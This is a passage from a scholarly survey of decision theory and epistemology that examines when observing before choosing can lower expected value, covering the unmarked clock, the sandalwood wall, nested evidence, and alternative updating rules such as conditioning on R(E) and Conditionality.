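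In Cohen and Comesaña's model, the observer can distinguish any two appearances, however similar. Nobody's introspection is that good, although the assumption may be no more extreme than others that decision theorists make, such as exact credences in every proposition. Cohen and Comesaña report in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm* (2013) that Williamson sees no value in their models.

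Greco and Stalnaker defend the KK principle in another way. On their view, an observer gets knowledge from the clock when conditions are normal and her inner state carries information about the hand. The state carries the information that the hand is within a certain range if, under normal conditions, she could be in that state only when the hand was within that range. They argue that the state also carries the information that she knows this, because the link between the state and the range holds necessarily. Williamson objects that what counts as normal can vary, including what counts as normal light, clear air or good eyesight. If so, an observer might be unsure how much she learns from a normal glance.

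Part of the dispute is about language. John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor argue that people's inability to tell what they know is a problem for Stalnaker's theory of conversation. Almotahari and Glick, in *Context, Content, and Epistemic Transparency*, reply that the theory relies on presupposition, an attitude that is transparent to the person who has it. Even if speakers can tell what they presuppose, the bettor may still be unable to tell what she has learned from a glance.

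### Acting on evidence she does not know she has

One might wonder how the bettor can act on the evidence that Ahmed and Salow describe, even if she has it. This objection assumes that a rational agent chooses by surveying her credences and working out the expected utility of each option. The bettor can't do this if she doesn't know what her credences are.

Ahmed and Salow reject that account of rational choice. They think an agent is rational if she makes the choices that fit her beliefs and desires, whether or not she knows what these are. In an old example they use, a dog following its quarry reaches a place where three paths meet. It smells that the quarry did not take the first or the second, and sets off down the third. This is the rational choice given what the dog believes, and taking the first path would not have been, even though the dog has no opinions about its own beliefs. Similarly,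 some philosophers deny that anyone has beliefs, but their choices can still be irrational.

A milder objection is that the bettor must know which bet she prefers. This is a problem for the original case, because if she noticed after looking that she wanted ODD, she could remember that she always ends up wanting the losing bet and buy EVEN instead. Ahmed and Salow answer with a variant in which she gets a slightly longer look whenever the hand is at an odd number. The extra time lets her see the hand's exact position but is too short for her to notice. At an odd position she becomes certain that D is odd. At an even position her evidence is the same as in the original case, and she becomes 2/3 confident that D is odd. She therefore buys ODD wherever the hand is, and since she knew that she would, she learns nothing from noticing that she wants it.

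In this version, she is equally likely to gain 40 cents or lose 60 by looking, so looking is worth −10 cents on average, which is still worse than not looking. Positive introspection also holds, so the KK principle alone does not rule this version out.

### How sharply her credence peaks

The original calculation gives equal credence to the three positions that the bettor leaves open, but one might expect her to be most confident in the middle one. If the hand were at 52 and she gave 52 a credence of 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, she would buy EVEN and win.

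Let x be her credence in the true position after looking, and y her credence in each neighbour, so that x + 2y = 1. Both neighbours have the wrong parity, so her credence in the wrong parity is 2y. Let each bet cost c dollars and pay one dollar. Looking hurts her as it did before only if she wants neither bet beforehand and wants the losing bet afterwards. Her credence in each parity is 0.5 beforehand, so the first condition requires c to be greater than 0.5. The second requires c to be less than 2y. A price can meet both conditions only if 2y is greater than 0.5, so y must be greater than 0.25. She won't also buy the winning bet at such a price, because her credence that it will win is x, which is then less than 0.5.

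| Credence in true position | Credence in each neighbour | Credence in wrong parity | Result of looking if each bet costs 55 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Buys the losing bet, loses 55 cents |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Buys the losing bet, loses 55 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Buys neither |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Buys the winning bet, gains 45 cents |

So her credence can peak at the true position, as in the second row, and she will still lose. If she started with equal credence in every position, conditionalizing on {51, 52, 53} would have left those three credences equal, so she cannot have reached the second row that way. Jeffrey's rule would be a natural way to describe the change, but Graves's theorem for that rule does not rule out her loss, because condition M fails. Supposing that her final credences will peak at 52, she is now certain that the hand is at 52, but M requires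 her to be only 0.4 confident.

Ahmed and Salow suggest how her credence could be above 0.25 in each neighbour and zero in the positions just beyond them, when one might expect it to fall off steadily. Receptors in the eye might fire fastest for the hand's true direction and more slowly for directions further away, following a bell curve. If she can rule out a position only when its receptors fire below some threshold, her credence could fall slowly near the true position and then drop sharply to zero.

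They also imagine that she has often guessed the position after a glance, and that she was right one time in three and never off by more than one position. This record would support a credence of 1/3 in each of the three positions. But we would also expect this record if her guesses were ordinary measurements with random errors. In that case, if she guessed 52 and bet on ODD, she would win two times out of three. So the record gives no reason to think that she would lose every time.

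### If the description is wrong

Ahmed and Salow argue that looking first, when looking is free, is not obviously good advice. People who give this advice don't usually restrict it to observers who can always tell what they have learned. If the advice depends on a disputed claim about perception, it is not obvious, even if it turns out to be good. An observation doesn't have to be partitional for the advice to hold, and Dorst argues for a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. But the clock violates the weaker conditions too, so anyone who relies on them still has to explain why a glance at the clock is not as Ahmed and Salow describe it.

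Someone who thinks Ahmed and Salow are probably wrong about the glance may still have reason to keep the bettor from looking at the clock. Suppose her adviser has credence q that she would respond to a glance as they describe, and credence 1 − q that she would respond to a noisy appearance that she can identify exactly. For bets at 60 cents, looking is worth −60 cents in the first case and about 6.7 cents in the second, so its expected value is negative whenever q is greater than 0.1. An adviser who was 85 percent sure that Ahmed and Salow had misdescribed the glance should still tell her to choose without looking. The threshold would be different for other bets.

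## Which non-partitional observations break the guarantee

Looking at the unmarked clock costs the bettor money wherever the hand is, but some other non-partitional observations with overlapping contents can never hurt anyone. Whether looking can hurt depends on how the contents overlap and whether they are always true.

### A harmless overlap

In the earlier example, the wall is either red in normal light or white under red lamps. If evidence has to be true, the viewer's evidence is E(red) = {red} and E(white) = {red, white}, and the two sets overlap in the red world.

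Das offers her a gamble that gains $100 if the wall is red and loses $10,000 if it is white. She is 0.99 confident that it is red, so the gamble's expected value is 99 − 100 = −1 dollars, and she declines it if she chooses without looking. If she looks first, she accepts it in the red world. In the white world, looking doesn't change her credences, so she still declines. Looking is therefore worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 dollars.

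Looking can't hurt her in any other decision either. For this wall, the general formula is:

V(look) = Cr(red) × u(best({red}), red) + Cr(white) × u(best({red, white}), white)

Since {red, white} includes every world, best({red, white}) is a₀, the option she would choose without looking. Subtracting V(now) leaves:

V(look) − V(now) = Cr(red) × [u(best({red}), red) − u(a₀, red)]

No option does better in the red world than best({red}), so the difference is never negative. She does at least as well as a₀ if she learns something and sticks with a₀ if she learns nothing, and she doesn't need to know which has happened.

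### When the evidence can be false

Now suppose that evidence can be false, so that E(red) = E(white) = {red}. Her credence in red then rises from 0.99 to 1 in both worlds. Das has her choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and nothing otherwise, and a sure payment of 0.995. Before she looks, the bet is worth 0.99, so she prefers the sure payment. After she looks, the bet seems to be worth 1, so she takes it. V(look) is 0.99 and V(now) is 0.995, so she should choose without looking.

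Any possibility of false evidence leads to a case like this. Suppose the agent thinks that world w might be actual, and that in w her evidence would rule w out. She is offered a gamble that loses a lot in w and gains a little everywhere else, with stakes that make her narrowly decline it now. If w is actual, looking makes her certain that it isn't, so she accepts. Whatever she does in the other worlds, her gains there can't make up for the loss. In the wall example, the gamble could gain 1 if the wall is red and lose 100 if the wall is white. Its expected value is −0.01 by her present credences, but after looking she would accept it whether the wall is red or white.

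In the clock example, line 3 of Good's proof counts each world three times, but with false evidence it leaves a world out. The content {red} is true only in the red world, so line 3 includes the gain of 1 and omits the loss of 100.

Das doesn't find this failure surprising, because an agent who thinks some of her evidence may be false has an obvious reason to be wary of it. It is more surprising that looking can hurt an agent whose evidence is always true, even if positive introspection also holds.

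### True evidence from two senses

In Das's main example, the viewer looks at a wall and smells it. She is 0.99 confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. Her credence is 0.005 that it is white sandalwood under red lamps, and 0.005 that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. She has conclusive evidence that the wall isn't both white and made of ordinary wood. Each sense gives her evidence only when it is accurate, and she can't tell when one of them has failed.

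She can take a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both red and made of sandalwood, or a sure payment of 0.9925.

| | RS: red, sandalwood | WS: white, sandalwood | RO: red, ordinary wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Evidence | {RS} | {RS, WS} | {RS, RO} |
| Credence in RS after | 1 | about 0.995 | about 0.995 |
| Payoff if she chooses at once | 0.9925 | 0.9925 | 0.9925 |
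| Payoff if she looks and smells first | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In WS, she smells that the wall is sandalwood, which rules out RO. In RO, she sees that it is red, which rules out WS. In RS, she rules out both. Her evidence always rules out at least one of WS and RO and never rules out RS, so her credence in RS always rises. She then always prefers the bet, which by her present credences is worth only 0.99. Looking and smelling first therefore lowers her expected payoff by 0.0025.

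Positive introspection holds here, because whenever she learns that the wall is sandalwood, she would also learn this in every world she leaves open, and the same is true of its colour. So philosophers who dismiss the clock case by defending the KK principle cannot dismiss this case in the same way. Negative introspection fails, because in WS she has no evidence that the wall is red but leaves open a world where she would have it.

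The loss is small because she starts out nearly certain of RS. Geanakoplos gives an example with the same structure but less confident credences, in which the agent gives 3/7 to the world that corresponds to RS and 2/7 to each of the others. He is offered an even-money bet on the first world. Before observing, he declines because the bet's expected value is −1/7 of the stake. After observing, he always accepts because in every world he is at least 3/5 confident of winning. A second bettor who observes nothing can take the other side and expect to gain 1/7 of the stake, even though the first bettor always knows more.

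### Biased inquiries

Das calls an observation of this kind a biased inquiry. Given the agent's prior credences, an inquiry is biased in favour of a proposition H if conditionalizing on E(w) raises her credence in H in every world w. She can therefore be sure in advance that she will become more confident of H. A partitional observation can't be biased. Her prior credence in H is then the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, so they can't all be higher than her prior credence.

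Das proves (Proposition 3) that if an inquiry is biased in favour of some H, looking lowers expected value in some decision. Let p be the agent's present credence in H and c the lowest credence in H she might have after looking. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays 1 if H is true and a sure payment halfway between p and c. She now prefers the sure payment, but after looking she will prefer the bet whatever she observes. V(now) is (p + c)/2 and V(look) is p, so looking lowers expected value by (c − p)/2. The sure payments of 0.995 and 0.9925 in the wall examples are calculated this way.

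Looking can also hurt when an inquiry isn't biased. Das offers a gamble to the viewer of the wall that is crimson, rusty red or cardinal red. The gamble gains $100 if the wall is rusty red and loses $450 if it isn't. She starts with a credence of 0.8 in rusty red, so the gamble is worth −$10 and she declines. If the wall is rusty red, she learns nothing and still declines. If it is crimson or cardinal red, her credence in rusty red rises to 8/9, so she accepts and loses $450. Looking therefore has an expected value of −$90, although her credence in rusty red doesn't rise in every world. On the unmarked clock, the bettor's possible later credences in any proposition average out to her prior credence in it, so the clock isn't biased either.

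Propositions 1 and 2 describe when bias is possible. Both concern regular priors, which give every world a credence above zero.

Proposition 1 covers observations that satisfy both introspection conditions and never leave the agent with contradictory evidence. For these, factivity holds if and only if no regular prior makes the inquiry biased. If factivity holds, the observation is partitional, so the inquiry can't be biased. If factivity fails, some world w isn't in E(w). The introspection conditions make E(v) equal to E(w) whenever w is in E(v), so w can't be in E(v) for any v. The agent therefore becomes certain that w isn't actual whichever world she is in, so the inquiry is biased against w. The red wall with false evidence is an example.

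Das calls observations divergent if, whenever the agent's evidence in two different worlds leaves some world open in common, there is also a world where her evidence leaves both of the original two open. By Proposition 2, if observations satisfy factivity and positive introspection, then divergence holds if and only if no regular prior makes the inquiry biased. The sandalwood wall isn't divergent, because the agent's evidence in WS and her evidence in RO both leave RS open, but there is no world where her evidence leaves both WS and RO open.

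Das proves by induction on the number of worlds that divergence prevents bias, but there is a shorter argument. Call a possible content maximal if no other possible content properly includes it. Suppose E(x) and E(y), the evidence in worlds x and y, are both maximal and overlap. By divergence, the evidence in some world z leaves both x and y open. By positive introspection, E(z) includes both E(x) and E(y), and since these are maximal, all three are the same. So different maximal contents never overlap, and factivity ensures that together they cover every world. Her prior credence in H is then a weighted average of her credences in H given each maximal content, so there is at least one maximal content given which her credence in H is no higher than her prior. She learns that content in some world, and her credence in H doesn't rise there.

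If divergence fails, Das finds two worlds whose contents overlap but which no possible evidence leaves open together. He gives them equal credence and puts more than half of the total credence on the overlap. Any evidence that leaves one of them open rules out the other and has a prior credence above 1/2. Conditionalizing on it therefore less than doubles the inquirer's credence in the remaining world, so her credence that one of the two worlds is actual falls. The inquiry is biased against that claim.

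Cases like the sandalwood wall arise whenever an agent has several sources of evidence, any of which might fail without any sign, and knows that at most one will fail. The version of the clock case in which the agent gets a longer look at odd positions has the same kind of overlap, and is biased in favour of odd numbers.

### Nested evidence

Geanakoplos had already found exactly which observations are safe for every prior and every decision in a 1989 discussion paper from Yale's Cowles Foundation. The 2021 version makes only minor corrections. The observations must satisfy factivity, which he calls "nondelusion", positive introspection, which he calls "knowing that you know", and nestedness, which requires that whenever two possible contents share a world, one includes the other.

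His theorem says that if an observation meets all three conditions, looking never lowers expected value, whatever the agent's prior and decision. If it fails any of them, looking lowers expected value for some prior and decision. He proves slightly more, since he compares the observation both with not looking and with any partitional observation that never gives more information.

Nested observations are safe for the same reason the red wall is harmless. By nestedness and factivity, the maximal contents form a partition. Let M be one of them. In some worlds in M, the agent learns only M and chooses best(M). In the other worlds in M, she learns a smaller content, which by positive introspection lies inside M. The largest of these smaller contents don't overlap either. If N is one of them, she learns N or something more specific in exactly the worlds where N is true. Switching from best(M)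 to best(N) in those worlds can't lower her expected payoff. The same argument applies to the contents inside N, and so on until there are no smaller ones.

Geanakoplos shows why this argument needs positive introspection with an example that has three equally likely worlds, a, b and c. The agent learns nothing in a or c, and in b he learns that a isn't actual. What he learns is always true, and the possible contents are nested. A bet gains 3 in c and loses 2 in a or b, so its expected value beforehand is −1/3, and he would decline it without looking. If he looks, he still declines in a and c, even though he would win in c. In b, he thinks that b and c are equally likely, so he bets and loses 2. Since b has probability 1/3, looking has an expected value of −2/3.

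If nestedness fails but the other conditions hold, there are two worlds whose contents overlap without either including the other. Geanakoplos gives zero credence to every world except these two and one that they both leave open. This produces the structure of the sandalwood wall.

Das objects that a prior that gives some world no credence may be irrational when there are only finitely many worlds. If an agent's evidence leaves a world open, it plausibly supports that world to some degree. An agent who gives the world no credence would also be willing to accept, without compensation, a bet that loses money in that world and pays nothing in any other. So this proof doesn't show that a non-nested observation can hurt an agent whose prior gives every world some credence.

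The proof is easy to repair. The two worlds and the one in their overlap get credences in the ratio 2 : 2 : 3, and the rest of the agent's credence can be divided among the other worlds in any way. The bet gains 1 in the overlap world, loses 1 in the first two, and pays nothing elsewhere. The remaining worlds then don't affect whether the bet has positive expected value, and observing still lowers the agent's expected payoff.

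Das gives an example with a regular prior, in which an agent examines a wall that may be red or white and may be made of sandalwood or ordinary wood. The example includes a fourth world, WO, where the wall is white and made of ordinary wood. Colour and wood are independent, and the agent is 0.99 confident that the wall is red and 0.99 confident that it is sandalwood. In WO, both her senses fail and she learns nothing. A gamble gains $100 in RS, where the wall is red and made of sandalwood, and loses $5,000 in any other world.

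| | RS | RO | WS | WO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Credence in RS after | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Payoff if she looks and smells first | 100 | −5,000 | −5,000 | 0 |

Before she looks or smells, the gamble is worth about −$1.49, so she declines it. Looking and smelling first is worth −$0.99. This observation is divergent because WO leaves both RO and WS open. It isn't biased, because her credences stay the same in WO. It still leaves her worse off because the contents aren't nested.

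Geanakoplos interprets nestedness as a property of memory. Suppose someone receives two reports, each of which is good or bad. If he remembers every good report and forgets every bad one, he remembers only the first report after good then bad, and only the second after bad then good. His evidence has the same structure as the wall with four worlds, so it isn't nested. Suppose someone else remembers both reports if they are the same, only the first after good then bad, and neither after bad then good. Her evidence is nested, because if she remembers a report, she also remembers any that came before it. Although she forgets some reports, her memory can never make her worse off than if she had received none. Geanakoplos proves that one can describe any true and nested evidence in this way, if necessary after splitting some worlds into several copies.

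### Knowing one's own choice

In several of these cases, the agent doesn't always know what she is doing. Geanakoplos says that an agent always knows what she is doing if, in each world, she makes the same choice as she would in every world she leaves open. In RO, the viewer accepts the gamble and leaves open RS, where she would also accept it, so she knows that she is accepting. But in WO she declines it while leaving open worlds where she would accept, so she doesn't know that she is declining. For agents who always know what they are doing, a weaker condition can replace both nestedness and positive introspection.

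A proposition is self-evident if it can't be true without the agent learning it, which means that E(w) entails it in every world w where it is true. An observation is positively balanced if, for every self-evident proposition P, there is a way to assign each possible content a weight of zero or more so that:

- for each world in P, the weights of the contents that include it add up to 1;
- for each world outside P, the weights of the contents that include it add up to 0.

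If the weights may be negative, the observation is merely balanced. Geanakoplos proves that a true and positively balanced observation never lowers expected value for an agent who always knows what he is doing. Geanakoplos also argues that if an observation is false in some world or isn't positively balanced, it lowers expected value for some prior and decision.

The weights correct the miscount in Good's proof. On the unmarked clock, each position is in three contents, so a weight of 1/3 on every content gives each position a total of 1. The bettor loses money there only because she buys ODD at some positions and EVEN at others, without knowing which she is buying. If she always knew which she was buying, she would have to make the same choice at neighbouring positions, and therefore at every position. That choice would be best given each of the 60 contents, and adding up the 60 comparisons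 with weights of 1/3 shows that it would also be best given her prior credences.

The sandalwood wall with three worlds is balanced but not positively balanced. Only {RS, WS} includes WS, and only {RS, RO} includes RO, so each of these sets needs a weight of 1. Together they give RS a total of 2, so {RS} would need a weight of −1 to bring the total down to 1. Knowing which action she takes doesn't protect the viewer here, since she takes the bet in every world.

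Das uses the fourth world, WO, to show that whether the prior is regular matters for agents who know what they are doing. WO doesn't help to balance the contents, because the proposition that WO isn't actual is self-evident and needs the same impossible weights as before. But in WO the viewer leaves every world open, so if she knows what she is doing there, she makes the same choice in all four worlds. Her credences in WO are her prior credences, so that choice is a₀, and looking changes nothing. If WO had zero credence and she could ignore it, she would be back in the three-world case, where looking can hurt.

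If an agent has a regular prior and always knows what she is doing, and the observation satisfies factivity and positive introspection, then looking is safe in every decision if and only if the observation is divergent. When it is divergent, she chooses best(M) throughout each maximal content M, and since these contents form a partition, Good's proof applies to them. When it isn't, some regular prior makes it biased, and an agent with that prior takes the losing bet in every world of the decision from Proposition 3. She knows what she is doing because she makes the same choice in every world. Without the assumption that agents know what they are doing, the observation has to be nested for looking to be safe in every decision.

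### Errors in processing information

Geanakoplos reads every non-partitional structure, including the racegoer's, as an error in processing information. One such error is taking a signal at face value. An order to produce 100 widgets might reveal the boss's mood or the state of the industry to someone who had time to think, but most people just learn that they have to make 100 widgets. He also includes limits that we wouldn't normally call mistakes. For example, someone who finds a proof of a theorem knows that the theorem is true, but someone who doesn't find one can't conclude that it is false.

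Geanakoplos's results show how much error an agent can make without harm. The racegoer who can't face bad news, for instance, is never worse off than he would be with no news. Geanakoplos also proves that if traders make only errors that meet his three conditions, they won't speculate against each other in equilibrium when they have no other reason to trade.

Geanakoplos also describes the same agents as knowing exactly which signal they have received but being wrong about what it indicates. On this description, the viewer of the harmless red wall receives either "red" or no news. She gets no news only if the wall is white, but she treats no news as equally likely whichever colour the wall is, so it doesn't change her credences. Any non-partitional observation has an equivalent description of this kind, with a partition and a mistaken prior about signals.

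Das's viewer, like the viewer of the three shades of red, has no such error to correct, because she can't tell when one of her senses fails. If this description is right, looking can hurt a fully rational agent.

### Whether evidence has to be nested

Dorst denies that evidence can have the structure it has in the sandalwood wall example. His argument uses two paintings, either of which might be a fake, but it also applies to the wall. In RO, the viewer leaves open only RS and RO, so she is certain that if the wall isn't both red and sandalwood, it is red. Since she leaves RS open, this conditional must be true in RS. In RS she is certain that RS is actual, so she must be certain of the conditional there too. By the same reasoning from WS, in RS she is also certain that if the wall isn't both red and sandalwood, it is white. It seems irrational to be certain of both.

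Dorst avoids this by dividing RS into several worlds. In one, her access to the colour is more secure than her access to the wood, and in another the reverse is true. In RO, the only RS-world she leaves open is the one where colour is more secure, and in WS it is the one where wood is more secure. The two contents no longer overlap, so her evidence is nested.

Das replies that nothing in RO would let her rule out one of these worlds. Suppose she knew exactly how the wall would look and smell because she had been through a simulation beforehand. In RO she then learns by sight that the wall is red, and learns nothing by smell. She can't work out from either how secure her access to the wood would have been if the wall had been sandalwood. Das also considers the view that when one sense fails, the other stops giving evidence too. Her evidence would then be nested, because she would learn nothing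 in RO or WS. But a person whose sense of smell is unreliable can still learn a wall's colour by looking at it.

The argument about conditionals also has a weak point, because it assumes that "if the wall isn't both red and sandalwood, it is red" expresses the same proposition in RO as in RS. Someone who thinks that which proposition a conditional expresses depends on the speaker's evidence could reject this. Dividing RS just to keep the guarantee therefore seems hard to justify, unless there is an independent reason to think that evidence from different senses always comes in an order.

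It is also unclear whether the viewer can avoid the problem by treating only appearances as evidence. Das imagines someone who expects scalding water from a tap and for a few seconds mistakes an ice-cold sensation for a hot one. She has no evidence that the sensation is hot, but she can't tell that she lacks it, so negative introspection fails even for appearances. If she might misjudge either of two sensations in this way, but never both at once, that would recreate the problem of the sandalwood wall.

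The table lists the observations discussed here. "Guarantee" means that, for any regular prior and any decision, looking never lowers expected value. The last column also assumes that the agent always knows what she is doing.

| Observation | Factivity | Positive introspection | Nested | Divergent | Positively balanced | Guarantee | Guarantee if she knows her own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
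| Red wall, evidence always true | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two reports, remembered in order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red wall, evidence can be false | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sandalwood wall, three worlds | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sandalwood wall, four worlds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Worlds a, b and c | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
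| Wall in three shades of red | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unmarked clock | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

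## Changing the learning rule or fixing the choice in advance

An agent who knows that a glance would mislead her can refuse to look, but she might be able to do better. She could look and then update by some rule other than conditionalization. Or she could decide in advance how her bet will depend on the world, so that her later credences have no effect on it.

### Conditioning on having received the evidence

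Good's proof fails when the worlds where E is true are not the worlds where the agent learns E. The proposition R(E), "E is the strongest thing I have learned", is true in exactly the worlds w where she learns E, that is, where E(w) = E. She learns one strongest proposition in each world, so the R-propositions always form a partition, even when the learned propositions overlap or are false. If she conditionalizes on R(E) instead of E, line 3 of the proof holds and looking never lowers her expected payoff.

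Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, credits this rule to Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield. In the handkerchief example, the person asking gets the evidence "teal or ochre" only if the handkerchief is ochre, so under the new rule she becomes certain that it is ochre and declines the gamble. After "rose or teal" she still gives each of those colours a credence of 1/2 and accepts the gamble. Asking is now worth (−2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, up from −1/3.

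The rule works even when the evidence is always false. Pettigrew imagines someone who is 50-50 about rain and whose evidence will be the opposite of the truth. Conditionalizing on that evidence would make her certain of a falsehood. But she gets the evidence "rain" only when it will stay dry, so if she conditionalizes on having received it, she becomes certain of the truth.

On the unmarked clock, the bettor receives {51, 52, 53} only when the hand is at 52. She therefore becomes certain that it is at 52, buys EVEN, and gains 40 cents. The same happens at every other position, so looking is worth 40 cents.

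### The argument from accuracy

Another argument for the rule doesn't involve bets. Ahmed and Salow cite Aaron Bronfman and Schoenfield as arguing that, in cases like the clock, ordinary conditionalization doesn't maximize expected accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance from that value. The table applies this measure to the bettor's credence that D is odd, and then sums it over her credences in all 60 positions.

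| | Squared error about odd or even | Squared error about the position |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| After conditionalizing on E | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After conditionalizing on R(E) | 0 | 0 |

So glancing and then conditionalizing in the ordinary way improves her opinions about where the hand is but worsens her opinion about whether its position is odd.

Gallow sets out Schoenfield's general argument. A plan for updating assigns a credence function to each R(E), and the agent will have those credences in every world where R(E) is true. She should therefore choose the credences that she expects to be most accurate across those worlds. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, meaning that every probability function assigns itself a higher expected accuracy than it assigns any other, these are her present credences conditional on R(E). Conditionalizing on E would give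 her the best credences for all the worlds where E is true, whether or not she learns E there. This is the same miscount as at line 3 of Good's proof. Hild instead defends conditionalizing on R(E) by trying to show that someone who plans to update in any other way will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Philosophers who think that agents can't always tell what their evidence is often also accept conditionalization. Given these results, they seem to have to deny either that conditionalization is the rational rule or that the rational rule maximizes expected accuracy. In *Accurate Updating*, accepted in August 2024, Schultheis argues that this dilemma is genuine, but thinks the usual argument for it relies on assumptions these philosophers would reject.

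### Whether the bettor could follow the rule

Under the new rule, a bettor who can't tell neighbouring positions apart ends up certain of the exact position. But Ahmed and Salow's description of the clock assumes that nobody could learn anything so exact from a glance.

Gallow concludes that Hild and Schoenfield's rule doesn't really apply to inexact evidence. If a glance makes it rational for the bettor to be certain that the hand is at 52, then in one good sense her evidence is that the hand is at 52, and evidence of that kind forms a partition. Hild and Schoenfield use "evidence" for what an agent learns from experience, and allow that she may rationally be certain of more than that. In Gallow's sense of "evidence", their rule is just conditionalization for agents who can always tell what their evidence is.

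A defender of the rule can reply that the bettor who conditionalizes in the ordinary way already has different credences when the hand is at 52 than when it is at 53, so something in her must already vary with the exact position. The new rule uses no finer information than the old one. It only attaches different credences to each state she might be in. Ahmed and Salow can't easily object that she doesn't recognize which state she is in, because they hold that she can act on evidence without knowing that she has it.

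### Rules for agents who misread their evidence

This reply works only if the bettor's response never varies by accident. Gallow imagines a person in a windowless room with a screen and a ring of four numbered buttons. A display outside the room shows the person's credences. She tries to press the button whose number appears on the screen, and each button changes her credences in a way she arranged beforehand. But the buttons are close together and her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring one without noticing. The screen represents what experience teaches her, and the buttons represent her planned responses to it.

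Schoenfield's argument assumes that this person can choose which credences she will have when the screen shows 2. In fact she can only choose what each button does. Button 2 takes effect whenever she presses it, including when the screen showed 1 or 3 and her hand slipped, so the credences she assigns to it should allow for those cases. Gallow proves that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, the most accurate plan available to her is this one:

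New credence in H after the response planned for e = the sum over all f of Cr(H, given that experience taught f) × Cr(experience taught f, given that she makes the response planned for e)

Suppose the bettor at the 60-position clock makes the right response 80 percent of the time and the response for each neighbouring position 10 percent of the time. If she makes the response for 52, her credence will be 0.8 in 52 and 0.1 in each of 51 and 53. She buys EVEN at 60 cents and is right four times out of five, so looking is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20 cents. She is also unsure which response she made, and her credence that it was the one for 52 is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66.

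If she instead planned to become certain of a position, she would make the same profit at this price but lose money at others. Suppose each bet costs 90 cents. Once certain that the hand is at 52, she would buy EVEN, for an expected return, by her prior credences, of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 cents. Under Gallow's rule, her credence would be only 0.8, so she wouldn't buy at that price and would lose nothing.

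Gallow's rule gives her the same credences about where the hand is that she would have if she conditionalized on which response she made. Her possible responses form a partition, so Good's proof covers any bet that depends only on where the hand is. If she is certain to respond as planned, the rule is the same as conditionalizing on R(E).

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) also start from agents who are unreliable at carrying out their plans. Someone who plans to be fully confident in every truth, for example, will probably end up fully confident in some falsehoods. Wolfgang Schwarz describes their model as one where the agent guesses which world is actual and applies her update rule to that guess. If the actual world determines her guess, the plan with the greatest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the set of worlds where she would make that guess.

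One example is the red wall that might be white under red lamps, in the version where evidence can be false. The viewer guesses "red" in both worlds, so this set contains both, and her credence in red stays at 0.99. She keeps the sure payment of 0.995 that ordinary conditionalization would have led her to give up. The rule helps less in the clock case. If each position leads the bettor to a different guess, the rule makes her certain of the exact position, just as conditionalizing on R(E) does.

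Both proposals therefore treat inexact observation as a kind of unreliability in the observer. In *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, Schwarz admits that this is puzzling at first sight, since an agent might not know what her evidence is and still respond to it perfectly, but he thinks the assumption makes sense. The assumption does, however, change the example. Ahmed and Salow's bettor always conditionalizes correctly, and the hand's position determines her credences. Gallow's bettor makes random errors, and for bets on the hand's position she is much like the observer with a noisy appearance in Cohen and Comesaña's model. We have a good rule for real glances if they are like this, but accepting the original description of the clock leaves us with a rule that makes the bettor certain of something she apparently can't see.

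### Letting the act depend on the world

Ahmed and Salow keep conditionalization but replace the advice to look before choosing with a principle they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent will let her action depend on the correct answer to a question whenever she can do so without giving anything up. The principle is about choice and, despite its name, is unrelated to conditionalization.

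Suppose an agent can bet on heads (H) or on tails (T) when someone tosses a coin that may be biased. She can also make her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She then chooses among four policies:

| Policy | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Heads | Heads |
| HT | Heads | Tails |
| TH | Tails | Heads |
| TT | Tails | Tails |

HH and TT are the two original bets, since they ignore the rain. In general, let M be the agent's menu of options and let Q be a question, meaning a partition whose members are the possible answers. Let M(Q) be the set of policies that assign an option from M to each answer. For every option a in M, M(Q) contains the policy "a, whatever the answer", which has the same payoff as a in every world. So the best policy in M(Q) is at least as good as the best option in M.

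This proof assumes only that the agent's preferences can be put on a numerical scale, so that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has a higher number. She doesn't have to maximize expected utility, and she can have the preferences Allais described. Someone whose preferences don't fit any such scale, perhaps because she can't compare some of her options, might reject the principle. But many who work on imprecise credences accept that adding options to a menu never makes an unacceptable option acceptable, and Ahmed and Salow point out that Conditionality also follows from this.

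The agent never has to learn the answer to Q. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone who places her bets through a computer that can detect what the coin is made of. She can't observe this and might never find out, but she can program the computer to bet on heads if the coin is made of one material and on tails if it is made of another. Good's theorem gives her no advice about this, while Conditionality recommends using the computer. (One could tie an AI system's action to its overseer's answer by a similar mechanism.)

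Conditionality applies only to partitions because a policy has to assign exactly one act to every world, not because of anything about perception. Suppose the plan is to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive. Nobody can carry this out for a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is Japanese and has four-wheel drive, and the plan gives no instruction for a Citroën 2CV, which meets neither condition.

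### From Conditionality to Good's theorem

Ahmed and Salow show that Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if one adds two premises:

- **Questions.** Any observation gives the complete answer to some question that one could specify beforehand.
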